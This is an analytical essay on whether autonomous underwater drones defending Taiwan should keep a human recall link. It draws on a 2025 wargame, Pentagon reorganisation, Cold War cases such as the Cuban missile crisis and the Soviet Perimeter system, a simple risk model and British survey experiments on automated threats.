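*Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) describes a two-day wargame on underwater drones that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, held in November 2025. One team played the United States, another played China, and a third ran the game and judged the results. The American team had small, expendable drones with a range of more than 1,000 kilometres, which the organisers assumed would be available within a few years. The drones stayed submerged and mostly followed plans loaded before launch, and their operators recovered most data only afterwards.

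The game opened with a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan, and the United States sent drones to watch. In the second turn, a Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coast guard vessel and then exploded, apparently hit by a torpedo or an underwater drone. The Chinese team assumed that the United States was involved, declared a full blockade and struck bases on Taiwan. In a real crisis, Washington might not know whether one of its own silent drones was responsible, and would struggle to deny involvement convincingly.

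By the third turn the two sides were fighting over access to Taiwan. In the Taiwan Strait, China destroyed the drones faster than the Americans could replace them. The drones did better in the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, where swarms sank Chinese warships. The game ended with the war still escalating, and the participants concluded that such drones would be useful but not decisive.

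The American team's leader also found that the drones were poor at signalling resolve, because hardly anyone could see them. This makes it hard for a single force to both stay hidden and serve as a commitment device.

Silence also makes it harder for a drone to identify its target. Garlauskas and his contributors note that swells of one to two metres would often block the view from a mast about one metre high, and that identifying a ship more than a few nautical miles away would be difficult. A single small drone also locates sounds poorly. Several drones can reduce the error by comparing readings, but only if they can communicate well with one another.

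The game can't show how well these drones would perform in a war, because the organisers assumed the drones' capabilities and people judged the outcomes. It also didn't examine how anyone would authorise an autonomous attack, although the report warns that current Pentagon restrictions might be hard to meet without a link to someone authorised to release the weapon. Albacore, a company that develops underwater drones, funded the project and gave technical advice but did not help write the report.

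### From Replicator to a proposed command

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) has absorbed Replicator, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. The group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion for 2027. Senator Roger Wicker said it would lead on larger attack drones and small uncrewed boats, as Verkkouutiset's *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran* reports. These are closer to what a force near Taiwan would need than the small drones in a parallel programme, Drone Dominance. The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones under that programme, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*.

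The organisation has since changed again. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he aims to establish by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it. Two weeks after the announcement, an assistant secretary said that a new task force under Special Operations Command would take over DAWG (UA.News, *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*). Congress had not yet approved the 2027 funding.

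The command "remains a concept", according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president can create it under existing law, but the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with narrower purchasing powers. On 19 October, the leaders of Project Agincourt published a letter promising to choose systems by their performance in competitions, exercises and combat, but MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* notes that it gave no date for operational testing to begin. By early December they had issued an internal memo with near-term deadlines for the command, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. These announcements mostly concern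 money, organisation and purchasing, so they contain little information about which orders a future weapon would accept after it had begun an attack.

### Listening without transmitting

A weapon that never transmits can still receive an order to stop. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles already work this way. A shore station broadcasts at very low frequency, the submarine picks up the signal with a wire or buoy trailed near the surface, and the crew does not reply. An enemy can trace the broadcast to the shore station, whose location is no secret, but cannot use it to find the submarine.

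This would be harder for a small underwater drone. It may have no room for a suitable antenna, and coming near the surface makes it easier to detect. It could instead come up to listen only at set times. Its commanders would get no acknowledgement, so they would have to keep repeating the order without knowing whether the drone had received it. Receiving orders is easier for flying drones and uncrewed boats because their antennas are already above the water.

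Jamming and the risk of detection therefore do not justify cutting contact completely. Jamming means designers must decide what a weapon should do when its link fails, but the weapon gains nothing by ignoring an order that gets through. The risk of detection is a reason to switch off the transmitter. Only the danger of false orders gives commanders a military reason to switch off the receiver as well.

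### When the enemy can jam or forge a recall

Defenders of severed contact can reply that an enemy can jam or deceive any receiver, so a recall is least dependable in a war. The argument from jamming is weaker than the one from deception. If China jams the recall, the weapon continues its attack, as it would have without a receiver. A jammed receiver makes things worse only if commanders trusted it too much and set a looser trigger condition than they would have without it.

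China's interests also depend on whether the attack is a mistake. If American drones mistakenly began sinking ships during a Chinese exercise, both governments would want the drones to receive the president's order to stop, so Beijing would have good reason to turn off its jammers. But it might not understand in time what was happening, and captains under attack would probably jam every frequency they could.

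A forged recall is more serious because, in a real invasion, one successful forgery could turn away the entire force. Engineers can reduce the risk by building a receiver that accepts only a stop command and cannot change targets or install new software. It needs less code, so it has fewer flaws to exploit, and an enemy who did break in could disarm the force but not order it to attack.

Fear of forged orders is also a poor reason to cut contact at the moment of decision. By then, the Taiwan force would have been accepting orders for months or years. A Chinese hacker who could forge orders could send one an hour before the fleet reached the midpoint, while the receivers were still on. Commanders could prevent this only by closing the receivers on the day of deployment, and they would then lose all control of the force.

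Authentication can prove that the sender of an order had the key, but not that the sender was acting freely, and better engineering cannot fully close this gap. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect Chinese airborne troops to try to remove Taiwan's government during the landings. Taiwanese officers might reasonably want weapons that would ignore a surrender order from a captured leader, and the Norwegian directive of 1949 required officers to treat such orders as false. Requiring several people in different places to approve a recall would make coercion harder but would also slow down a genuine order. An American president would be in far less danger of capture during an invasion of Taiwan, so this argument is much weaker for a US-controlled force.

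## The argument for keeping a way to stop the strike

Most international crises end without a war. The United States and China confronted each other over Taiwan in 1954–55, 1958 and 1995–96 without going to war. People who want to keep a way to recall a strike start from this record. Leaders and officers who doubt the first reports can wait for better ones and meanwhile look for terms that both sides will accept. A strike that nobody can stop takes that time away when a mistake would do the most harm.

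Defenders of cutting contact can read the same record differently, because fear of American force may have ended those crises. A day-by-day look at one crisis can help show what the delays changed.

### October 1962

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that an American U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. He and most of his advisers at first favoured an air strike. He kept the discovery secret for six days while they argued. In that time the head of the Air Force's Tactical Air Command told him that even a large strike would probably miss some of the missiles. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead, announced it on 22 October and put it into force two days later.

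The delay also protected Kennedy from dangers he did not know about. There were about 42,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, not the roughly 10,000 that American intelligence estimated, and they had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an air strike followed by an invasion, which might have met a nuclear response that nobody in Washington expected. American officials learned about most of these weapons only decades later.

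Kennedy kept delaying a confrontation at sea. Khrushchev ordered most of the ships carrying weapons to turn back, and on 25 October Kennedy let a Soviet tanker through the blockade. The next day the Navy boarded its first ship, a Lebanese-registered freighter under Soviet charter. This was less of an affront to Moscow than boarding a Soviet vessel would have been.

On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. This closely resembled a trigger condition, because Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier that if this happened, American aircraft would attack the missile site responsible. The military expected to retaliate, but Kennedy held off. Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without permission from Moscow, so retaliation would have punished Khrushchev for a decision he had not made. That evening Robert Kennedy, the president's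 brother and attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would publicly promise not to invade Cuba, and privately assured him that American missiles would leave Turkey. The next morning Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

A machine programmed with the rule of 23 October would have struck, and it would have been working correctly, because the president had approved the rule and the event it described had taken place. But when he approved it, he could not have known who would give the order to fire or how close the two governments would be to a settlement.

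Waiting made a later air strike more dangerous, because by 27 October the CIA believed that most of the medium-range missile sites were ready to fire. Kennedy also declined to order a strike, rather than recalling one already under way. A president in the Taiwan example could likewise decline until the trigger. After that, only a recall could provide the kind of delay that Kennedy used.

Glaeser's *Driving Toward Nuclear War* calls it a scandal that the United States and the Soviet Union came so close to nuclear war for relatively minor strategic and political gains. One cause the article examines is what happens when military units leave their peacetime footing. The Soviet submarines sent towards Cuba were an extreme case.

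### The submarine B-59

On the day Anderson died, American warships found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. They did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, a 2020 law journal article by Leys, gives the best-known version of what happened on board. The submarine had been out of contact with its command for two days, the temperature inside had reached 45 degrees Celsius, and the crew thought the Americans were trying to kill them. The officers already had permission to use the torpedo without asking Moscow. Vasili Arkhipov, whom Leys describes as the second-in-command, believed the Americans were not attacking and refused to give his consent, which Soviet rules required for a launch.

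Witnesses disagree about much of what happened on B-59. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo while the submarine was still underwater, and calmed down after talking to Arkhipov and the political officer. Arkhipov said in 1997 that the most dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead, firing and blinding the officers on the bridge with searchlights. He thought the captain could easily have believed that war had begun and dived at once. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, doubted that Savitsky had ever ordered the torpedo readied. Former officers also disagreed about whether a captain could fire it without an order from Moscow.

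In all these versions, Moscow had no quick way to stop B-59. The United States had sent the Soviet government a description of the signals American ships would use to tell submarines to surface, but the crews apparently never received it. The case is therefore weak evidence for the value of a recall from headquarters, and better evidence for having someone near the weapon who can reconsider. An uncrewed vessel has no such person, so stopping its strike depends on a message from outside.

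### Bombers that turned back unless ordered on

The US Air Force had already faced a version of this problem with its nuclear bombers. It wanted them in the air before Soviet missiles could destroy them on the ground, but the warning that sent them up might be false. From the late 1950s it used a procedure first called Fail Safe and later positive control. Crews flew towards their targets as far as a set point outside Soviet territory. They turned back unless they had received an order to attack and had checked it against codes they carried. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, dozens of B-52 bombers were in the air at any time under this rule.

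The important feature is what happens when no message arrives.

| Design | No message arrives | A genuine order to stop arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Positive control | The bomber turns back | The bomber turns back |
| Strike with a recall | The strike continues | The strike stops |
| Severed contact | The strike continues | The strike continues |

Positive control protects best against a false trigger, because someone must send an order for the attack to begin. It also gives an enemy the most to gain from jamming. If the Soviet Union had blocked the order to attack, the bombers would have gone home. China could stop drones near Taiwan in the same way. A strike that goes ahead unless recalled avoids this weakness, but commanders must then get a message through to stop a mistaken strike before it causes a war.

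Keeping armed bombers in the air was dangerous in itself. B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and the United States then ended these routine flights.

### Giving the other side a reason to stop

A threat works only if the other side can avoid the punishment by complying. Leys takes this point from Schelling, who held that coercion needs believable assurances as well as believable threats. Suppose a Chinese fleet has passed the midpoint of the Taiwan Strait and lost its first ships. If Beijing thinks Washington can halt the drones, it has a reason to turn the fleet back. If nobody can halt them, the ships are in as much danger going back as going on, and their captains may as well try to land. Cutting contact with the drones may help deter China from crossing the midpoint, but it also makes China less willing to retreat afterwards.

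Designers could program the drones to spare ships that turn back. But China could then order its fleet to turn away until the drones ran low on power, and resume the crossing afterwards. A person able to recall the drones could decide whether a retreat was genuine, though they might guess wrong.

Ending a war raises the same problem. British and American troops fought at New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Ghent, because the news had not crossed the Atlantic. Leys uses the battle as a model for autonomous weapons that fight on after a ceasefire. The comparison is a little loose, since the United States had not ratified the treaty and the war was not formally over. But both armies would have obeyed an order to stop if they had received one. In his 2018 article, Leys points out that the Japanese soldiers who held out after 1945 were almost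 harmless, so Japan's promise of peace remained credible. A government with several hundred armed drones still beyond its control could not promise peace as credibly.

A government that can stop a strike can also disown it more convincingly. In another of Leys's hypothetical crises, a Russian air defence battery shoots down a Turkish military jet carrying several prominent politicians, and Moscow says the software may have malfunctioned. Nobody can check whether this is true. The United States does not want to fight Russia, so it can treat the attack as a possible accident and press for inspections instead of retaliating. Leys acknowledges that leaders might retaliate anyway to protect their credibility.

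In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump suggested that an Iranian officer had done it by mistake. Leys gives this as a real example of this way out. Trump also cancelled a retaliatory strike, by his own account ten minutes before it was due, after hearing that it might kill 150 people. Accounts differ on whether American aircraft were already in the air.

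If American drones mistakenly attacked a Chinese fleet, the president could announce within minutes that it was an accident. Beijing would have little reason to believe this while the drones went on sinking ships. A recall command would let the president prove it by stopping them. But if Beijing knew the drones could be recalled and the attack continued for twenty minutes, it might conclude that Washington wanted the attack to continue.

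Leys expects less public anger when a clash destroys only machines. He contrasts the American outcry when Iran detained ten US sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized a Navy underwater drone that December. This would help little after a false trigger near Taiwan, because the Chinese ships would have crews.

### Speed

Horowitz's 2019 article "When Speed Kills" examines how autonomous weapons might affect deterrence. According to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, GovAI's summary of his talk on the subject, he is concerned that the weapons may operate faster and that people may have less control over what happens on the battlefield.

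Fighting at machine speed can bring victory or defeat sooner. According to Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, Horowitz argues that speed could encourage a government to strike first. But uncertainty could discourage it, because leaders might not trust their own weapons and would not know how the enemy had programmed its weapons to respond. Horowitz's article does not predict that these weapons will necessarily make crises more dangerous, but NTI's *Risky Business* reports that he saw a potentially "large risk" to crisis stability, the absence of pressure to strike first when tensions are high.

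Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains that leaders who fear losing before they have time to think may give subordinates advance authority to launch nuclear weapons, or plan to launch as soon as they receive a warning. Time pressure also makes people rely on quick, intuitive judgement (psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 1) instead of slower reasoning (his System 2).

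Faster software can also give leaders more time to consider an attack by recognising it sooner. Near Taiwan, a system that detected an invasion fleet loading in port could give the president many hours to question the evidence. The president would lose much of this benefit if the same system began an irrevocable attack as soon as the fleet crossed a line.

Horowitz doubts that governments would readily give up control, because leaders generally avoid limiting their choices about escalation and militaries want full control of their weapons, especially those that can cause mass destruction. He notes that in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" the use of nuclear weapons. That promise did not cover conventional drones. Even so, if he is right about leaders, Beijing would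 have another reason to doubt that an American president had cut contact.

It is still unclear how large the danger is. Horowitz writes that the evidence does not support "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one" about how advances in algorithms will affect nuclear stability.

### People make mistakes too

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. Leys writes that they based this on reports from the ship's computerised Aegis defence system. The US military's inquiry put more of the blame on the crew. Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The inquiry concluded that stress and the expectation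 of an attack had probably distorted their reading of the data.

The crew's working communications did not save the airliner. Only about seven minutes passed between its takeoff and the missile launch, and the missiles hit within seconds, so a recall would have been useless. The case is stronger evidence that people can misjudge even with good information. Horowitz argues more generally that tired, angry or undertrained people make fatal errors, and that algorithms might reduce them. Leys grants that a soldier may also fire the first shot against a commander's wishes, but thinks commanders can predict how soldiers will interpret orders better than they can predict how an autonomous weapon will.

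People may fail to use a recall when they should, or use it when they shouldn't. Automation bias can cause the first mistake. In his 2020 article, Leys describes this bias as the tendency to assume that a computer is more likely to be right, or to fear the blame for overruling it. He adds that militaries may train soldiers to trust their machines so that the two work better together. In 2003, operators who trusted their system in this way let it shoot down a British aircraft.

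Commanders who can stop a strike may also stop one that was justified. A president might halt the drones believing that a real invasion was an exercise, and China could encourage this mistake by announcing an exercise beforehand. Suppose the chance of an invasion in a given year is 2 per cent, and the president would wrongly stop the response one time in ten. The yearly chance of losing the drones' help in this way is then 0.2 per cent. The mistake could cause Taiwan to lose the war, but it would not start one, because China would already have invaded.

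### When severing contact would lower the risk of war

Four quantities determine whether severing contact would prevent more wars than it caused:

- *D* is the yearly chance of a deliberate attack that severing contact removes, compared with a recallable system.
- *f* is the yearly chance of a false trigger.
- *r* is the chance that a recall would stop the mistaken strike early enough to prevent a war.
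- *q* is the chance that the crisis would have become a war anyway. (In the game of chicken, *q* stood for something else.)

If contact is severed, every false trigger leads to war. Some of those wars would have happened anyway, so the false triggers add *f* × (1 − *q*) to the yearly risk. With a recall, only the strikes that nobody stops lead to war, and they add *f* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *q*). The difference between the two is *f* × *r* × (1 − *q*). Severing contact lowers the overall risk of war only if

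*D* > *f* × *r* × (1 − *q*)

The first two rows below differ only in *f*. The last two show what happens if recall works half as often, or if war was already likely.

| *D* | *f* | *r* | *q* | *f* × *r* × (1 − *q*) | Lower risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.64% | Recall |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.32% | Severed contact |
| 0.5% | 1% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.32% | Severed contact |
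| 0.5% | 1% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.32% | Severed contact |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them for a real force. With the values in the first two rows, the two designs are equally risky when *f* is about 0.78 per cent, or one false trigger every 128 years on average. Commanders could learn very little about which design was safer from 30 years without a false trigger. The chance of going that long without one is about 74 per cent if the yearly chance of a false trigger is 1 per cent, and about 86 per cent if it is 0.5 per cent.

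The formula also assumes that all these events are rare, so their chances can be added together and years in which two of them happen can be ignored. It also assumes that every war is equally harmful. If a war that began with a false trigger did twice as much harm as a war China chose to start, the right side would double, and recall would be the better choice even at *f* = 0.5 per cent.

It also assumes that every false strike nobody stops leads to war. Iran did not go to war with the United States over Flight 655, although drones sinking a Chinese fleet would be a much greater provocation. If only half of such strikes led to war, the right side would halve, and cutting contact would be safer even at *f* = 1 per cent.

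The formula uses the same *f* for both designs, which may overstate the risk of severed contact, because engineers who knew that nobody could correct a mistake might choose a stricter trigger condition. Suppose this cut *f* from 1 per cent to 0.7 per cent, with *r* and *q* still at 0.8 and 0.2. False triggers would then add 0.56 per cent to the yearly risk under severed contact and 0.16 per cent with a recall and the looser trigger. The gap of 0.40 per cent is smaller than *D*, so severing contact would be safer. But a stricter trigger would also miss more real invasions, which would give China less to fear and make *D* smaller. Whether *D* could be as large as half a per cent at all depends on how far automatic threats persuade an adversary.

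## Does an automatic threat persuade an adversary?

Supporters of severed contact and supporters of a recall disagree first about how much an automatic threat would deter an adversary. Suppose the chance of a Chinese attack on Taiwan is 2 per cent a year while the president can still recall the American force. For *D* to be half a per cent, as in the examples above, cutting contact would have to deter a quarter of those attacks. No historical case tests this, because no government is known to have announced such a force and then faced an invasion. The best evidence comes from experiments in which people read about an automated nuclear threat and said how they would respond. Writers often cite Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand", but that system responded to a broken link with its commanders in almost the opposite way.

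### Three experiments in Britain

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report three experiments on British respondents. They recruited 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024. They registered their predictions before collecting the data.

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia. Britain, as a NATO member, has promised to help defend Estonia.

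Respondents first read a vague warning in which Putin told NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or use strike aircraft against them. The text also said that Russian radar and satellites could detect either, but it contained no threat to use nuclear weapons.

Russia then explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon immediately at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. In the ordinary version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, a computer would make it, and artificial intelligence would launch the weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated one, they also confirmed that Russia had switched the system on.

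In February 2024 the researchers dropped the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real automated system might well include an override. The MPs saw this milder wording too. Each member of the public read either the ordinary threat or the automated one. Each MP read both, in random order, which made it easier to detect a difference in the small sample of MPs.

The researchers asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, how likely it was to use one by mistake if NATO did not, and whether Britain should help to cross the line. The table shows how the answers changed when the explicit threat was automated. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if automation had no effect.

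| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sample size** | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| **Text gives the computer the final decision** | Yes | No | No |
| **Belief that Russia would carry out the threat** | 12.3 points higher (p < .001) | Significantly higher | No significant difference |
| **Willingness to back down** | Higher (p < .05) | Higher, but not significantly | About 9 points higher (p ≈ .02) |
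| **Expected risk of an accidental launch** | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference |

Members of the public found the automated threat more believable. In September 2023, 20 per cent of those who read it strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the ordinary threat. But 42 to 47 per cent supported crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this support partly to Britain's promise to Estonia and partly to a suspicion that Russia was bluffing.

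The MPs' answers are harder to interpret. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent under both threats, yet they were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated. The nine-point drop is a net change of ten or eleven people in a sample of 117. With a p-value of .02, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. On the full seven-point scale, the average answer moved by less than a fifth of a point.

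Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. They may then have backed down to avoid the worst outcome. This explanation assumes that MPs dislike uncertainty itself, since a 39 per cent chance of a nuclear attack carries the same expected harm however confident they are in the figure. Alternatively, MPs may have thought they could justify a retreat to voters more easily if a computer was making the threat. With so few MPs, some of the effect may be due to chance.

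### Stating a threat and automating it

An explicit threat was also more convincing than a vague one. After the vague warning, 35 per cent of the September 2023 sample thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. The MPs' average estimate rose from about 34 to about 39 per cent when Putin stated the threat openly, and automation added less than one point.

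Explicit threats also had a drawback for Russia. After an explicit threat, members of the public saw Russia as more threatening than after the vague warning, and more of them wanted a significant rise in military spending. Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted that automation would strengthen these reactions further, but they found no significant increase. They think alarm about Russia may already have been so high that it had little room to rise.

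This means automation has less of a downside for a government that would have made an explicit threat anyway. But if the United States gave up its vagueness over Taiwan and announced an automatic strike force, its threat would become explicit as well as automatic. Chinese hostility might then grow even if automation alone made no difference.

### Accidents and the reward for backing down

In September 2023, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line and by over 13 points if it did not. On these figures, crossing the line added no more danger under the automated threat than under the ordinary one, so backing down would have reduced Britain's risk no more than before. The comparison is rough because people may have had different lengths of time in mind when they answered the two questions.

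Respondents nevertheless became more opposed to crossing. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could itself persuade a target to back down. That makes sense if Russia would switch the system off once the crisis ended. If Russia left it on, Britain would still face the risk of a mistaken launch after abandoning Estonia.

The MPs did not share the public's worry. They put the risk of an accidental launch at about 26 per cent with the ordinary threat and 28 per cent with the automated one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Schwartz and Horowitz think the MPs may have had more faith in the testing a government would do before switching such a system on. They add that leaders may therefore be slightly less reluctant to adopt one than some people believe.

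### From Estonia to the Taiwan Strait

None of the experiments compared an automated threat that leaders could cancel with one they could not. The September 2023 wording came closest to describing severed contact, because it included a sentence saying that a computer had the final decision. When the researchers removed that sentence, the effect on the public's willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. But the MPs read the milder wording and still became more willing to back down, so the results do not show that the computer's final decision caused the effect. To test this, researchers would need to show every participant the same automated threat and vary only whether Putin could still stop the launch.

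The scenario also left no doubt that the system existed. Outside an experiment, a government would have to convince its adversary of this. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that the government would be very unlikely to share the source code, because doing so could expose a weakness. It would also have a reason to bluff, since a false claim might bring the benefits of automation without the risks. They think such a claim would be more believable from a government that was losing on the battlefield, or from an autocracy that did not trust its own military. The United States would fit neither description on the eve of a Chinese landing. Still, they argue that an adversary that only suspects the system is real may think harder about backing down.

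Putin's threat was nuclear, and it protected a conquest. Carrying it out could have led to Russia's own destruction, so an adversary had good reason to doubt that a human would do it. Automation could remove some of that doubt. A threat to sink landing ships with conventional drones is already easier to believe, so automation would add less credibility.

In other ways, the Taiwan threat should be easier to make effective. Schwartz and Horowitz note that scholars generally consider it easier to deter an action than to force someone to change course, and that threats to block an attack may succeed more often than threats to punish one. They expect automation to help with both deterrence and coercion, but leave conventional weapons for future research.

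The respondents also did not face the pressures of a leader in a crisis, such as having a fleet at sea and generals demanding an answer. Public opinion still matters somewhat, because it can influence the people who decide. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and British and American government employees. Favourable public opinion made them more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. It also made nuclear threats by third parties seem more credible to them. Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, so British evidence may be a poor guide to how much public opinion would constrain them.

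Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes they found "meaningful but modest", and they do not recommend that any country automate nuclear launches. A fall in support among MPs cannot be converted directly into a lower chance of war. But if we generously assume that severing contact with the Taiwan force deterred 9 per cent of Chinese attacks, *D* would be 0.18 per cent if the chance of an attack was otherwise 2 per cent a year. The extra risk from severed contact was at least 0.32 per cent in all four rows of the earlier table, so a recall would be the safer choice in each.

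### How Perimeter worked

Soviet engineers devised Perimeter in the 1970s. Published accounts, based largely on interviews with former insiders, describe roughly this sequence:

1. The General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, activates the system in a crisis. According to Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, it does so by sending a radio station near Moscow a message that contains part of the codes for unlocking the missiles.
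2. Sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. Schwartz and Horowitz list radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors.
3. If the sensors detect an explosion, the system checks whether it still has a link to the General Staff. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* adds that if the link works and there are no further signs of attack for between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down. It assumes that someone with the authority to order a counterattack is still alive.
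4. If the link is dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker. This could be a government minister or a 25-year-old junior officer.
5. If the people in the bunker go ahead, a buried antenna transmits the launch order to special rockets up to 600 miles away. In Blair's account, these fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and transmit the order directly to the nuclear missiles, so local crews have nothing to do.

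The Soviet military tested this last stage on 13 November 1984. A command rocket took off from the Kapustin Yar test site and relayed a launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and saw nothing remarkable in them at the time. The test showed that the order could get through, but not whether an officer who believed Moscow had been destroyed would send it.

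Accounts differ on how much that officer mattered. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out only "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) describes the people in the bunker as having a real choice. The journalist Nicholas Thompson asked Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who knew the system, what he would do alone in the bunker. Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." Thompson also observed that soldiers train to follow checklists.

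The two descriptions may be compatible, since the crew's task could have been mechanical on paper while the system still depended on their willingness to do it. According to Kirkus Reviews, the reporter David Hoffman wrote that Soviet commanders feared operators might have pangs of conscience and tried to push through a design run by computer. If Thompson's account is right, the commanders did not get that design. Many later descriptions, including the one in IEEE Spectrum, draw on Thompson's article, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation.

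Perimeter used a broken link as evidence that the leaders were dead. While the link worked, the bunker had no authority to launch, so living leaders could hold the system back by staying in contact. The Taiwan force, by contrast, would reject orders from living leaders. Perimeter also needed signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, whereas the Taiwan force would react to the position of ships.

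These conditions made a mistaken launch less likely but did not rule it out. RAND, an American research organisation, identifies three possible routes to an inadvertent nuclear conflict, one of which is the system falsely indicating an attack.

The United States prepared for the same emergency mainly by relying on people. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if, for example, they had lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

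### Why the Soviet Union kept it secret

A threat cannot deter people who have never heard of it. The Nautilus Institute's *cyber operations and nuclear weapons* includes clear communication among the things that make a nuclear threat credible. The film *Dr. Strangelove* makes a joke of this when the Soviet ambassador explains that his government was going to announce its doomsday machine the following Monday. Moscow never announced Perimeter during the Cold War. Blair described it in the *New York Times* in October 1993, almost two years after the Soviet Union collapsed. Perimeter therefore provides very little evidence about whether automatic threats persuade an adversary.

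*The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (The Dish, 2009) reproduces Thompson's three explanations for the silence. He suggested that the Soviets were extremely secretive, that they worried the United States would find a way to disable the system, and that they had also built it "to deter themselves", which he found the most interesting explanation. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes one of his Soviet sources, Zheleznyakov, who said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads".

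A Soviet leader who received a warning of incoming missiles might have had only minutes to respond. Launching at once would guarantee retaliation, but if the warning was false it would start a nuclear war. Waiting would avoid that mistake, but a real attack might destroy the leadership before it could give the order. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is real, and *s* the chance that the Soviet Union could still retaliate after waiting. If the leader thinks that failing to retaliate is as bad as starting a war by mistake, launching at once is better only if

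*p* × (1 − *s*) > 1 − *p*

If *s* is 0.2, the leader should launch at once when the warning is more than about 56 per cent likely to be real. If Perimeter raises *s* to 0.9, that threshold rises to about 91 per cent. The calculation does not depend on what the Americans know, so the system could reduce pressure to launch early even if it were secret.

Much of the support for this explanation comes from former Soviet insiders speaking many years later, and the explanation makes their work look good. Leaders would also have had to trust the system enough to wait for it. Viktor Yesin, a retired general who led the main staff of Russia's missile forces from 1994 to 1996, cast some doubt on that in an interview translated in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*. He said that if the United States deployed missiles in Europe, Russia would have no choice but to plan for a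 pre-emptive strike. According to the same report, Russia had modernised Perimeter, so even an improved system may not have made waiting seem safe.

If Perimeter did calm Soviet leaders, it was because the system would act when they no longer could. An American president who trusted the drones near Taiwan might likewise feel less pressure to bomb Chinese ports while an invasion fleet was loading. The drones could provide that reassurance while staying in contact with their commanders.

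## How a computer fault could start a strike

Cutting contact with commanders can lower the risk of war even if it deters few attacks, as long as false triggers are very rare. Supporters can argue that modern software is far better than Cold War software, and that engineers could test it until a fault was almost impossible. No strike system that cuts contact has an operating record, so the best evidence comes from missile warning systems, air defence batteries and uncrewed boats.

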